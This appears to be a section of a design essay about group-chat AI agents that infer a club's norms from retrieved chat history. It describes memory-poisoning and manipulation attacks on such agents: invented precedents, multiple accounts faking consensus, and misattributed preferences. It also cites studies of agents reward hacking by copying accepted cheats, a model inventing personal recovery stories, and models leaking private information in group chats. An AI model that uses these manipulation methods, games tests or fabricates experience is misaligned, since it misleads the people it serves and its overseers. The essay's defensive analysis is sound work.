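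Suppose 14 of the club's 20 members dislike public reminders, but each thinks the others don't mind. Nobody complains, and a few give the reminder a thumbs-up. An agent that predicted no objections to another reminder would be right, but the reminder would still bother most of the club. More history would not reveal this, because it would contain the same polite behaviour that misled the members. They would have to say what they think privately, and preferably anonymously.

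### What a skewed collection does to the output

An unrepresentative history does harm only if it changes what the model writes. Research on social stereotypes provides the best evidence that it would. In *Evaluating the Effect of Retrieval Augmentation on Social Biases*, Zhang, Zhou and Bollegala (2025) assembled 64,142 sentences from datasets that pair stereotypes with their opposites, such as "women don't know how to drive" and the same claim about men. They could then run the same RAG system on the stereotypes alone, the opposites alone, or both.

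The system retrieved ten sentences for each question and chose from fixed answers. In one question, a man and a woman are late for a board meeting, and the model has to identify the secretary. Nothing in the question settles this, so the correct answer is "unknown". The bias score is the percentage of stereotyped answers minus the percentage of answers that reverse the stereotype. These are the scores of four of the 16 models on gender questions with no clear answer:

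| Model | No retrieval | Stereotypes only | Both | Opposites only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 5.2 | 14.5 | 11.3 | 4.5 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 5.7 | 14.7 | 6.8 | 0.7 |
| Qwen2.5 72B Instruct | −0.5 | 12.2 | 5.8 | 0.8 |
| o4-mini | 2.1 | 9.7 | 7.2 | 4.8 |

Retrieving only stereotypes raised the score for all 16 models, including those that showed almost no bias without retrieval, while retrieving only their opposites lowered it for 13. In a test with three models, three retrieved sentences were enough to raise the score sharply. When the question contained the answer, the collection had much less influence on average.

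The retriever also affected the mix. From the collection with both kinds of sentence, BM25 returned 46% stereotypes and Contriever, an embedding retriever, returned 59%. Yet GPT-3.5's score was higher with BM25 (17.4 against 9.8). A developer therefore can't predict the output just by counting how many retrieved messages favor each side.

Retrieval does not always increase bias. In *Evaluating Social Bias in RAG Systems*, Parihar and Cheng (2026) gave Llama 3 8B passages from Wikipedia or a large web crawl, collections that nobody had selected for stereotypes. On the main set of tests, retrieval lowered the model's bias score from 2.72 to about 2.3, with decreases in nine of ten kinds of bias. When the researchers asked the model to reason step by step before answering, however, retrieval raised the score from 2.77 to about 3.5. The two studies used different measures, so their scores aren't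 comparable, but together they suggest that the contents of the collection matter more than retrieval itself.

This effect may carry over to a group's norms. Models relied on the retrieved sentences most when the question left the answer open, and an agent's question about what a club accepts is nearly always open. A skewed collection also had an effect even though developers have trained models to avoid stereotypes. A skewed chat history may sway a model more easily on a custom such as naming late payers, which is normal in some groups.

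The experiments support the prediction that a lopsided history pushes an agent's messages in the same direction, but they can't show how far. A collection made up entirely of stereotypes is more extreme than most chats, and Zhang and colleagues found that bias fell as they reduced the stereotyped share. Their sentences had no authors or dates, and those details might help a model discount one person's habit. Their models picked from set answers instead of writing messages.

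### The agent's own posts

An agent that posts in a chat also changes the history it will later search. Suppose the club's agent posts a public reminder every month for a year. The history then contains 14 public reminders, and the agent wrote 12 of them. Those 12 closely match any search for fee reminders because the same model wrote them, so they could fill the top five results.

Bots already write a substantial share of messages in some places. In the *Discord Unveiled* dataset, they account for 364 million of 2.05 billion messages, nearly 18%. Averages in *Slack Channels Ecology in Enterprises* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) imply that bots at a large technology company wrote about 15% of messages in project channels and 31% in IT support channels, but only 2% in social ones. A group of friends may therefore start with very little bot text, but that can change once a platform adds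 conversational agents. *GCAgent* (Meng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes AI characters that group chat members can call on by name. In the most active entertainment groups, more than 10% of conversations involved one. In a controlled comparison, adding agents raised message volume by 28.8%, though some of the extra messages presumably came from the agents themselves.

None of these studies measured whether agents later treated their own posts as precedents. The earlier probabilities for the club show how damaging this habit could be. After the first reminder and the "ouch", the agent estimates a 57% probability that the group has a norm against public naming. It posts two reminders anyway, and nobody objects.

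| How the agent treats its two unopposed posts | Probability of a norm |
|---|---|
| As if two members had posted them | 1.5% |
| Counting only the lack of objections | 35% |
| Counting only the lack of objections, if members seldom complain to a bot | 54% |

The first row is a mistake. When a member names a late payer, that is evidence he thinks it acceptable, but when the agent does it, only the members' reactions add information about the club. The last row assumes that even if there were a norm against it, a reminder from a bot would draw an objection 10% of the time, compared with 40% for a reminder from a person. Some PaperPing users saw no point in replying to a bot that wouldn't answer, so 10% may be closer to the truth, in which case silence is almost no evidence about whether the norm exists.

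A polite thumbs-up is worse, because the agent may count it as active approval. Members may also start to copy the agent, just as drivers in a littered garage were more likely to drop their handbills. The club would then have examples of people posting public reminders, and a real norm might follow, which would make the agent's earlier judgment of the club seem correct.

### Correcting the balance

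The most direct fix is to limit how many messages each member can contribute. With one message from each of five members picked at random, the chance of missing Priya falls from 92% to 75%. With one from each of the 20 members, it falls to zero, provided that she has written something relevant. Twenty messages of about 40 tokens each would add only about 800 tokens to the prompt. However, a member who has never mentioned fees would contribute either a message about something else or nothing. A cap also discards detail from the people who know most about the subject, such as the treasurer, whose second message on fees may be more useful than any other member's first.

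Giving each member equal weight is a choice about whose view counts. If the 17 members who have paid approve of public reminders and the three who haven't all object, equal weighting gives 85% approval, although the three would bear nearly all of the embarrassment. A club could reasonably decide that their objection is enough to rule out public reminders. It could also give more weight to the treasurer, who has to collect the money, or less to someone who hasn't played since spring. Leaving the messages unweighted is also a choice, because it gives the most weight to whoever types the most. Developers can at least make the weighting visible and let the group change it. They also need to decide what counts as a member, since one person with several accounts could gain extra weight.

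Balanced evidence may not lead to balanced output, either. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, GPT-3.5 was more biased with both kinds of sentence than with no retrieval. Instructions may not solve this. When the researchers added four worked examples of unbiased answers to the prompt, GPT-3.5's bias score with the stereotyped collection rose from 14.5 to 25.2. Having another model rewrite the retrieved sentences as a short, neutral summary lowered the score to 6.4 and also helped the other three models they tested. But summarizing a chat this way would be risky, because a neutral summary of the replies to a reminder might leave out reactions such as "ouch".

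Excluding the agent's posts from searches for precedents is easier to justify, because it would stop the agent from citing itself and requires only a reliable author label. But excluding them entirely would also remove the agent's only evidence of how this group reacts to a bot. It is better to keep each post with the members' reactions to it and count only the reactions as evidence. This still wouldn't remove the agent's influence on members who have copied it or used AI to write their own messages.

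A developer can also make sure that dissent reaches the prompt by searching for it separately or storing it in its own field. But one objection beside one approving message looks like an even split, whether the objector speaks for herself or for half the club, so the prompt should include how many people the search covered. Owolabi's dissent-recording system did well on group decisions but scored only 0.21 across all questions, compared with 0.35 for retrieving the original messages. Adding dissent records to the original messages would therefore be safer than replacing the messages with them. The agent should also avoid quoting a dissenter in the chat, since she may have had a reason for objecting quietly.

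The agent can stay silent when it has little evidence. A sensible minimum would count people rather than messages, because two reminders from one treasurer are evidence about only one person. Even five people is a small sample. If four of the 20 members object to public reminders, a random sample of five members would miss all four 28% of the time, and the people who wrote the top five messages are unlikely to be a random sample.

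A strict minimum would keep the agent silent in quiet groups, so it would collect no reactions there and never reach the minimum. It would also block harmless messages, such as a reminder to bring a spare shirt, if only one member had ever commented on such reminders. The minimum, like the threshold for speaking, should therefore rise with the harm an unwelcome message could do. The club's agent has evidence about naming late payers from only three people: a treasurer who left, a member who said "ouch" and a treasurer who asked for privacy. That is too little to justify a public reminder, and the evidence from two of the three is against one.

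## When someone manipulates the history

Anyone who can post in a group chat can add to the history an agent will later search, whereas an attacker trying to mislead Lewis and colleagues' question-answering system would have had to get a false passage into Wikipedia and hope that no editor removed it. Security researchers call planting content in an agent's stored history to distort its later behaviour "memory poisoning".

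The attacker can manipulate the history by posting in the chat, without access to the model or the index. In the sports club, a member who is tired of late payers could post messages that make public reminders look normal. If this works, the agent names the late payers to all 20 members under its own name, without mentioning the attacker. A member who owes money could instead post messages that make public reminders look forbidden. That would be harder to notice, because nobody sees a reminder the agent doesn't send.

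In a club of friends, someone who manipulates the history is most likely playing a joke on the bot, as one of Liv's groups did when it treated the agent as something to test and provoke. The risk is greater on a public Discord server that strangers can join.

Patlan, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *MURMUR*, tested whether one user's ordinary messages could change what a shared agent did for other users. Attack success rates ranged from 18.8% with GPT-4.1-nano to 84.9% with Claude Sonnet 4. These are old models, but they were already good at resisting prompt injection (instructions an attacker hides in a document or web page). On Slack tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 followed hidden instructions in 1% of tests and a malicious user's instructions in 98%. A model can learn to distrust instructions in documents, but an agent in a group is supposed to do what members ask. The researchers also succeeded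 against two real products, including the group-chat bot Continua, using their own accounts on their own Discord server.

### Four kinds of manipulation

| Kind | Example in the club | What the agent gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Invented precedent | A member describes a committee decision that never happened | What the club has accepted before |
| Simulated consensus | One person uses several accounts to approve of a public reminder | How many members approve |
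| Text taken as an instruction | A member writes a message meant to direct the agent, and the agent obeys it | Who may decide what it does |
| Misattributed preference | Tom doesn't mind being named, and the agent records this as Priya's view or the club's | Whose preference it is |

Unlike manipulation, open lobbying changes the norm in the ordinary way. If Tom argues that the club should name late payers and persuades the others, an agent is right to follow the new norm. He can also canvass support privately. If five members agree to back him and mean it, their thumbs-ups are accurate evidence, even though they arrive together. A useful test is whether the attempt would still work if every member knew about it. Tom's campaign would pass, but it would fail if all five accounts belonged to him.

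The agent's estimate depends heavily on whether the reactions are independent. Suppose each member's thumbs-up doubles the odds that the club accepts public reminders. Starting from even odds, five independent thumbs-ups raise the probability to 97%. If all five come from Tom, they should count as one and raise it only to 67%. The chat log may look the same either way, so a filter that discarded coordinated reactions would also discard honest campaigns.

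### How often poisoning works

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026), the broadest study so far, identifies four channels through which content enters an agent's long-term memory. The agent may obey an explicit request to remember something, follow a standing policy of saving whatever seems relevant, save a summary when its context fills up or a session ends, or turn a completed task into a reusable procedure.

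They then ran 3,240 test cases on two agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, both using the model GPT-OSS-120B. On average, 50.46% of the attacks got the false content into memory, and 41.05% of those influenced the agent in a later session. The results differed greatly between the two agents. In each cell below, the first figure is the share of attacks that reached memory, and the second is the share of those that later affected behaviour.

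| Class of attack | OpenClaw | HERMES |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit command | 18%, 44% | 43%, 86% |
| Conditional command | 68%, 14% | 76%, 93% |
| Repetition | 45%, 11% | 85%, 70% |
| Plausible false fact | 8%, 6% | 65%, 42% |
| False precedent | 32%, 12% | 73%, 35% |
| Corrupted procedure | Not applicable | 58%, 62% |

In this study, a false precedent is an invented record of a successful task, which is close to an invented precedent in a chat. Multiplying the two rates gives the share of attempts in which it affected later behaviour, about 4% on OpenClaw and 26% on HERMES. HERMES saves information more freely and loads its memory into every session automatically, whereas OpenClaw retrieves a memory only when the agent searches for it. An agent that posts unprompted has reason to work like HERMES, because it has to consult its record of the group without being asked.

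Dash and colleagues excluded cases in which several users share one memory, so their figures don't measure the risk in a group chat. Their attackers worked from outside, through web pages, emails and similar material, whereas a club member is already in the chat.

In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) attacked personal assistants through emails and calendar invitations. Across five memory designs and four models, the assistants stored the planted content about 98% of the time, and it changed their behaviour about 60% of the time. ExpeL, the design that did best, treats memories as examples of past attempts instead of established facts, and its rates ranged from 28% to 63%. But it followed 92% of ordinary prompt injections, far more than the other designs, so treating memories as examples does not by itself stop an agent from following instructions in them.

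Bu, Shen and colleagues (2026) showed in *Is it my preference?* that an attack can work without the false or malicious content used in both of these studies. Their agents read posts on a social platform for AI agents. The attacker's posts truthfully described a preference of the attacker's own user and were correctly labeled with their author, but the victims' memory systems often recorded the preference as belonging to the victim's user. Across five memory systems and six models, the victim then chose the attacker's tool in 92.37% of tests. In a harder version, it also passed private information to that tool in 69.57% of tests.

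Most of the damage happened when the systems wrote entries to memory. Mem0 credited the preference to the wrong person in 78% of the entries it stored, and Hindsight did so in 99%. Agents using A-MEM or Hindsight acted on correctly credited entries only 8% to 9% of the time, but on entries that named the wrong person over 90% of the time. A model that reviewed the posts for malicious content passed all of them, understandably, since they contained nothing false.

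The same confusion can happen without an attacker. In *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026), agents that shared memories between users sometimes acted on another user's preference, even though the memory had a source label and the prompt prohibited copying it.

A long history gives some protection, because planted messages compete with real ones for a place in the search results. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of five memory systems. The attack had less effect on every system when the memory already held about 50 harmless conversations, but it still reached later tasks in four of the five. With one system, Memora, it affected about 5% of later tasks, though 45% of test runs included at least one affected task. The 45% matters more for a group chat bot, because one bad message could humiliate someone in front of the whole club.

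The protection is also weakest on rarely discussed subjects, where the club needs it most. Its chat may contain thousands of messages about matches but only four about how to treat late payers, so a planted fifth message would have little competition. *MemoryDojo* also found that planted content spreads when an agent acts on it and then stores a record of what it did. Several such records can make the content look like an established precedent.

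### Why a false norm is hard to check

If someone plants a message claiming that Priya hasn't paid, the agent can check the bank statement. But if the planted message claims that the club names late payers, the agent has nothing outside the group to check it against. The club's written rules may not cover this, and the model's training covers only clubs in general.

*Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) measured how much a model's own knowledge helps it reject false claims. Models were given news reports containing false claims, some about facts they could have known and some about invented people. With three identical reports in the prompt, the small model phi4 accepted 24% of the false claims about facts it could have known and 90% of those about invented people. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures were 16% and 76%. The models accepted true claims about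 invented people at nearly the same rates as false ones, because they had only the reports to go on. A model is in the same position with a private club's norms, which it has never come across before.

Repetition made this worse for the smaller models. After a single report, phi4 accepted 21% of the false claims about invented people, and Llama 3.2 accepted 6%. After three copies, supposedly from different outlets, they accepted 90% and 71%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's increase, from 64% to 76%, was not statistically significant, but the model accepted every false claim when the three reports had different wording. Newer models may be more careful, but to do better, a model would need some sign of where the reports came from.

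A false claim about a norm can also become true, because norms in Bicchieri's sense consist of members' beliefs about one another. Suppose a member falsely claims that the club has always named late payers, and newer members believe it. They start to expect public reminders and think the others approve of the practice. If enough of them do, the club now has the norm, and their later messages supporting it are sincere.

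An agent could speed this up, because when the bot posts a public reminder, all 20 members see at once that public reminders happen here. The attacker therefore has to persuade only the agent, not the whole club. By the time someone traces the story to its source, the old norm may be gone, and restoring it would be another change the members would have to agree on.

### Knowing who wrote what

Provenance is the record of who wrote a stored item, when, where and in reply to what, and summaries often destroy it. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) found that when a model condensed an outsider's text into a memory, the result often read like the user's own history. Summaries written by one model led to unauthorised actions in 93% of the paper's synthetic test cases.

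Their remedy is a rule that a summary must never give information more authority than its source had. The platform, not the model, records where each memory came from, and a separate program checks that record before the agent acts. An action with outside effects needs a user's recorded confirmation, regardless of what the memory contains. In their tests, no unauthorised high-risk action got past this check, and confirmed actions still went ahead. The check fails if the labels are wrong or if an attacker tricks a real user into confirming.

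Under the rule, a claim has no more authority than the least authoritative source that supports it. This works well for permissions. An agent could use any member's message as background but would need the treasurer's recorded consent before naming anyone. The rule works less well for norms. If the treasurer asks for privacy and a new member agrees, a program that combined their messages would give the result only the new member's authority, even though the request now has more support. A developer should therefore store the messages separately.

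A provenance label shows who made a claim but not whether it is true, so the label is still accurate when a real member invents a precedent. Bu and colleagues showed that a correct label also doesn't help if the model ignores it. They added a reminder, built from the platform's own data, of whose conversation each post described. In a small test with one model, this cut the attack's average success rate from 94.32% to 32.36%. With the reminder, the attack succeeded 6% of the time against A-MEM and 57% of the time against MemOS. SpeakerMem-R1 addresses the same weakness by using separate fields for the source of a claim and the person it concerns.

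### Treating messages as evidence

A developer can tell the model to treat retrieved messages as evidence about the group, never as orders. If a member writes that the agent must name late payers, the agent should treat that as one member's preference.

Filters that try to remove instructions are a poor substitute. Torres and colleagues asked a GPT model to look for prompt injection in their attack texts. The model caught 85% of those that gave direct orders but only 6% of those that described false facts or made polite requests. The best filter in the study by Dash and colleagues detected 84% of attacks with obvious signs and 43% of those without. An invented precedent usually describes something rather than giving an order, so most would get through.

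A filter would also remove good evidence, such as the new treasurer's request for privacy, which is itself an instruction. Patlan and colleagues rejected several such filters for shared agents because members give instructions all the time.

They tried separating the history by task instead, so the agent saw only messages from people working on the same thing. This stopped all attacks from outside a task group, but the share of Slack tasks the agent completed fell from 81.3% to 66.7%, partly because the program sometimes put people in the wrong group. Separation doesn't stop an attacker in the same group, so it wouldn't protect a club where one chat covers everything, because everyone there is in the same group.

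### Copies, authors and accounts

Removing duplicates mostly stops repetition from passing as agreement when the copies are exact or lightly edited, but it can miss reworded copies, which an attacker can now produce with almost no effort. The text-matching program that Metales and colleagues used linked 92% of edited news reports to the original, but none of the reports that a language model had reworded.

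Removing duplicates from a chat can erase a real consensus, a problem that doesn't arise in news. If ten members each reply "agreed", the identical messages are ten people's opinions, so a developer should merge copies only when they have the same author.

Telling the model that several messages share a source can also help. When told that all three reports were reprints of one story, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted none of the false claims, though the two small models hardly changed. But *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) found that such an instruction can also make a model give less weight to evidence that isn't a copy.

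A limit on retrieved messages per author, which can help an agent include quieter members' views, is stricter but works badly against an attacker. Suppose the club's agent searches for messages about late payment and finds six. One member planted three of them, all claiming that the club names late payers. The other three are genuine rulings by the new treasurer: members should contact her privately about money, the captain may collect match fees openly on the day, and she handles junior players' fees through their parents.

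| | Planted messages in the prompt | Treasurer's rulings in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 3 | 3 |
| One message per author | 1 | 1 |
| One message per author, attacker has three accounts | 3 | 1 |

The limit reduces the three planted messages to one, as intended, but it also hides two of the treasurer's three rulings. If her ruling about match fees ranks first, the agent sees that she allowed open collection but misses her general request for privacy. If the attacker posts from three accounts, the limit is worse than no limit, because it restricts only the treasurer, who posts from one.

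The developer could exempt the treasurer on questions about money, or limit repeated claims instead of messages, so that her three different rulings all remain. The exemption would give attackers a reason to steal her account. Whoever runs the chat has to deal with extra accounts, and Patlan and colleagues recommend stronger identity checks and limits on how fast people can post. In a club of 20, an administrator can ask who an unfamiliar name is, but this isn't practical on a large public server.

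Even a perfect identity check would leave most of the danger. *Believed but Not Said* (2026) placed hostile AI agents in discussions with honest ones. With no attacker, 0.6% of the honest agents' private answers matched the false answer that an attacker would promote. One attacker raised this to 44.8%, and adding two more had a smaller effect, raising it to 60.5%. Other honest agents helped only modestly. On the same questions, 39.3% of honest agents in a group of ten ended up choosing the false answer, compared with 45.6% of those alone with the attacker. People may resist better than AI agents do, but these results matter here because an AI agent reads the club's history.

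### Approval and citations

Developers can also check content before the agent stores it. Torres and colleagues built a defence that does this. In its strictest version, one model scores each candidate memory on seven points, including its source and whether it could change the agent's behaviour, and a second model checks for signs that an attacker has misled the first. Another check screens memories when the agent retrieves them. Together, these checks reduced the attacks' average success to below 12% with three of the models and 20% with Llama 3.1 8B, with little loss of usefulness. But the attackers didn't know about the defence, and might have done better if they had.

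The scoring gives the user's own statements full trust, colleagues' statements slightly less and unknown senders' none, but in a group chat the attacker may be a colleague. The retrieval check also drops memories that contradict trusted information, so it will sometimes block a real change of norm. For example, if the system already trusted the former treasurer's practice, it could mistake the new treasurer's request for an attack.

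A person who knows the club would be better at spotting an invented committee decision, and could approve each norm before the agent stores it. This takes time and gives the approver considerable power. A treasurer who likes public reminders, for example, might never approve an objection such as the "ouch". The agent should therefore treat only approved norms as settled, but still be able to search the original messages, including objections.

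Finally, the agent can show its evidence, as PaperPing did by linking to earlier threads. Someone who was on the committee would then see at once that the decision was invented. Members can do this without special training, using knowledge that is not available to any classifier.

Citations can also expose a member who objected quietly. When a reminder names people, a correction in the chat comes too late to prevent embarrassment, so the agent should show the treasurer the evidence before posting. Members also may not check the citations. Checking afterwards is unreliable even when someone is assigned to do it. In *When Successful Collaboration Becomes an Attack Surface* (2026), an AI auditor reviewed the records of a team of agents that included a malicious insider, and 45.8% of attacks on one set of questions and 67.2% on another still succeeded.

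If a member disputes a false precedent, the developer can link the correction to the original message. The agent should not count silence as confirmation, because a planted message would then gain credibility each time the agent cited it and nobody objected.

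## What must stand beside retrieval

An agent could find the right messages, work out exactly what its group accepts, and still do harm by acting on it. A group may enjoy humiliating one of its members, pass on false medical advice, or share answers to an exam. Its chat history would accurately show that members approve, and better search would make the agent more certain of their approval.

### When the group approves of cheating

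Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems in which one of the tests was faulty. Agents could act honestly, by submitting correct code that failed the test or by reporting the fault, or they could cheat by writing code just to pass the test, which their instructions prohibited. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. Others worked in teams and could open a shared record of their teammates' code submissions, each marked as accepted or rejected. Among agents that found an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that found only honest work.

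That record is much like an index of precedents, since it contains past behaviour and the reaction to it. It was also accurate, because the automatic check had accepted the cheat. In their written reasoning, agents often said they copied the cheat because the check had accepted it.

Reminding agents that the record only described what teammates had done had little effect. When Vaid did this, 80% of agents using GPT-4.1 still cheated, compared with 86% without the reminder. Telling a model to treat retrieved messages as evidence rather than orders is therefore unlikely to stop it from copying a bad example. Marking the cheat as rejected helped more. But even though an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, 59 of 172 agents cheated after seeing one in the record, nearly always with a rejection beside it. After a warning from an honest agent, 20% cheated if the cheat had no label, compared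 with 82% if the record showed it as accepted.

The effect may be weaker in a chat. Vaid points out that agents could also learn from the record how to pass a test that every correct solution failed, whereas a model can write a cruel joke without being shown how. All the tasks were programming problems, and models differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat.

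Still, a prohibition in the agent's own instructions was not enough for most of the models. A developer could instead have a separate model check each draft against a few fixed limits, without showing it the precedents. Judging by Vaid's reviewer, such a check can catch most violations. The check should happen before the agent posts, because a message that reaches the chat becomes another precedent even if somebody later condemns it.

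### Norms that a bot can't follow honestly

A norm that is harmless among people can also be harmful when a bot follows it. In *Follow the Rules (or Not)*, Mittal, Kasson and colleagues (2026) studied five subreddits where people support each other in recovering from opioid use. The researchers compiled the communities' norms from written rules, 61 research articles, and a comparison of the highest- and lowest-scored comments on 50 posts. They then had GPT-4 answer requests for support and used another model to judge whether its replies followed each norm. Clinical experts also checked a sample of the replies for possible harm.

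One norm was to share personal experience. About 30% of GPT-4's replies did so, though a language model can only make such experience up. In one reply, it claimed to have quit the medication Suboxone. The experts warned that people may trust such stories too much, especially when they come with advice about doses. About 80% of replies used the communities' vocabulary, including words like "addicts". Members sometimes jokingly call themselves this, but the word can stigmatise people when a bot repeats it. When somebody wanted to stop taking medication, GPT-4 also followed the norm of validating their feelings, but didn't mention the risks.

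GPT-4 is an old model, and the study didn't test retrieval. But retrieval could make this problem worse, because members value first-person stories and an agent that searched for well-received replies would find them. An agent should therefore check whether a norm depends on the speaker being human before applying it. In the sports club, a member who has also owed money can write "I was three months late last year, so pay up, Tom" as a friendly reminder, but a bot that wrote the same message would be lying.

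### How far to defer to the group

The argument for deferring to local norms is that outsiders easily misjudge them. In LoSoNA's example, college friends answer bad news with a diagnostic question. A developer might find this rude, but the friends may prefer it to sympathy, and they are the ones who have to live with the norm. Broad limits would also defeat the purpose of retrieval, because an agent held to a developer's single idea of kindness would behave the same way in every group.

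The argument for fixed limits is that the people who approve of a practice are often not the people it hurts. If 19 members laugh at the twentieth, the chat history contains plenty of approval and may show no objection from the person being laughed at. False medical advice can hurt people outside the group, who had no chance to object. Deference to group norms is most reasonable when everyone affected belongs to the group and can object without much risk. Public payment reminders don't meet the second condition, because a late payer who complains about them draws more attention to the debt.

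These limits apply only to the agent. If it refuses to name Tom, the treasurer can still name him herself, so the club loses some convenience but keeps its custom. Developers can therefore justify stricter limits on an agent's conduct than on people's. They should keep the limits few and show them to the group, so that members know which behaviour came from the club and which from the company that built the agent.

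A workable order of authority would have four levels:

| Authority | Who decides | Example in the club |
|---|---|---|
| Law and safety limits | Legislators and the developer | The agent may not ridicule a member |
| Written rules | The club | The treasurer "shall remind members of outstanding fees" |
| Confirmed norms | Members, when the agent asks | Contact late payers privately |
| Inferred norms | The agent, from the chat history | Members probably dislike public naming |

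When two levels conflict over what the agent may do, the higher one takes precedence. A lower level can fill a gap or make the agent more cautious, but it can't grant a permission that a higher level withholds. In the club, the constitution assigns reminders to the treasurer, so the agent can't take them over just because others have posted reminders. The constitution doesn't specify whether to remind people in public, so a confirmed norm can settle that. An inferred norm can be a reason to stay silent, but it isn't enough on its own to justify a message that could hurt someone.

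Letting every level add caution also deals with written rules that nobody follows any more. If the constitution required a monthly list of debtors in the chat, but no one had posted one for ten years, an agent that simply obeyed the higher authority would post the list. Under this ordering, the inferred norm is reason enough for the agent to hold back and ask the committee whether the rule still applies. Nobody has tested the ordering as a whole, and people must still make the hardest decision, which is what belongs in the top level.

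### Messages that belong in another setting

An agent can breach someone's privacy even when it follows a harmless norm and its message is accurate. Tom might tell the treasurer privately that he has lost his job and will pay in March. If the agent then posts "Tom will pay in March, he's between jobs", it answers a question about fees correctly but tells 19 people what Tom told only the treasurer.

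The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity explains what went wrong. As Ruzzetti, Emde and colleagues (2026) summarise it in *MuPPET*, sharing information respects privacy if it follows the norms of the social setting. Those norms depend on the sender, the recipient, the person the information concerns, the kind of information and the terms on which it was shared. Only the recipients changed in the case of Tom's message, but that was enough to break the norms. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026) describes a similar problem in assistants with memory, where something a person wrote for one audience can reach another much later.

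Models are worse at keeping information private in groups. Ruzzetti and colleagues wrote a benchmark of 562 synthetic workplace chats in teams of 20, the same size as the club. A model speaks for one employee, has notes from that person's private conversations, and must answer a colleague's practical question. GPT-5.5 revealed private information in 26.71% of group chats, compared with 14.22% when only one colleague would see the answer. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures were 23.46% and 9.88%. These leaks occurred even though the prompt specified who should not receive the information. Existing privacy defences only partly reduced the leaks and made the answers less useful.

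It is safer to keep such messages out of the prompt. Liu (2026), in *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory*, stores each item with its audience, the set of people who were present when someone shared it. If *V* is the set of people who will see the agent's next message and *A* is the item's audience, the program may retrieve the item only if

*V* ⊆ *A*

which means that every viewer was part of the original audience. If the program can't identify a viewer, it retrieves only public items. The owner of an item can widen its audience with an explicit grant, and a summary of several items gets only the people common to all their audiences.

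In tests on 10,000 synthetic histories, a rule that removes forbidden items before the search kept all of them out of the prompts, as expected. Ordinary retrieval exposed at least one in 82% of its prompts. More usefully, the rule also improved the search. The share of permitted evidence that reached the top five results was 0.30 higher than with ordinary retrieval, because private facts about other people no longer took up places.

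Liu designed the rule for a personal assistant, and applying it to the club has awkward consequences. The new treasurer's private messages to late payers are the best evidence of how the club handles debts now, but the agent couldn't use them to write a group message. It would have to ask her for a description of the practice that everyone may see. When a twenty-first member joins, the rule would also exclude everything the other 20 wrote before, since the newcomer wasn't in the audience. A developer could make an exception where the platform already lets new members scroll back through the chat.

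The rule also can't detect a breach within a single audience, which Liu leaves out of scope. If the agent welcomed a new captain by quoting Priya's two-year-old "ouch" as proof that members dislike public reminders, Priya would have good reason to mind, even though everyone in the chat might already have had access to the message.

### Consent, deletion and platform terms

A developer who can access a message may not be allowed to store or use it. Slack, where PaperPing ran, has the most detailed published terms among the platforms considered here. Its developer policy (Slack, 2024) covers any software that uses its programming interfaces and prohibits collecting or using data "without obtaining proper consent". It also bans surveillance and building profiles of users beyond what an app needs to function.

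One member's decision to install a bot is weak consent on behalf of the other 19. The agent should at least announce what it reads and let people exclude their own messages. But the people most worried about a bot may opt out, and the agent could then miss the objections it most needs to find.

Slack's 2025 limits on reading channel history would not affect a bot that the club wrote for itself. In an October update, Slack (2025) stressed that its section on distributing apps also covers only apps offered outside the developer's own organisation. A company selling the same bot to many clubs could use Slack's live search if the bot is listed in Slack's official directory, but this service is poorly suited to an unprompted agent. Slack's *Using the Real-time Search API* describes it as a tool for responding to users, and a search in the bot's own name needs a token that comes with a new message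 or a mention. An agent triggered by a bank record has no such token. It could search on behalf of a member who has authorised it, which private channels require anyway, but that member can withdraw permission at any time. Slack also prohibits using the service to collect data unrelated to users' queries.

Deletion is simplest when the agent stores little. Slack's policy gives developers 14 business days to delete all associated data after a customer removes their app. A deleted message may also have contributed to a stored norm. In Liu's design, a derived item becomes unavailable once anyone revokes one of its sources. If Priya deleted her "ouch", the club's agent would likewise have to delete its copy, suspend any norm that relied on the message and look for other evidence for the norm. It should not take the deletion as a sign that she now approves.

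### Other ways to learn the same norm

Retrieval is only one source for the two lower levels of authority. The alternatives differ in how much work they need and in what they can reveal:

| Method | Effort | Speed of change | Unstated norms | Openness to correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | High for the developer, low for members | Fast, but old messages remain | Some, through reactions and gaps | Good if the agent cites its evidence |
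| Asking members | Low to build, but each question takes attention | Immediate | Those that members can describe and will admit to | Very good |
| Written rules | Members must agree on them and keep them current | Slow | None until someone writes them down | Very good |
| Fine-tuning | High, and repeated after each change | Slowest | Possibly, with many examples | Poor |

Fine-tuning is the weakest option for a small group because nobody can read a norm in a model's parameters or delete one member's contribution from them. Slack's developer policy also bans training a language model on users' data "under any circumstances".

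Written rules are easy to inspect, but a model may not follow them. In the recovery subreddits, GPT-4 complied with the rules on anonymity, trade in drugs and self-promotion in 94% to 99% of its replies, but followed the unwritten norm of citing sources in only 5%. Mittal and colleagues suggest making important unwritten norms explicit. But those communities also had a written rule against prescriptive advice, and 35% of the replies broke it.

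Asking members is the most direct way to learn a group's norms, and often the best, but the agent has to know what to ask. Almost any group would answer "What are your norms?" poorly. Retrieval can supply a specific question, and the group can keep a member's answer as a written rule.

### Turning a conversation into a rule

A chatbot called CHOIR already does something like this for research labs. Lee, Abbas and colleagues (2025) connected it to a lab's documents and to Slack. When a conversation contains something worth keeping, any member can mention the bot, which drafts an update to the documents. The member can edit the draft before sending it to the lab's director, who alone can approve it. The bot then reports the decision in the original channel. If the documents don't cover a question, the bot replies that they don't instead of inventing an answer.

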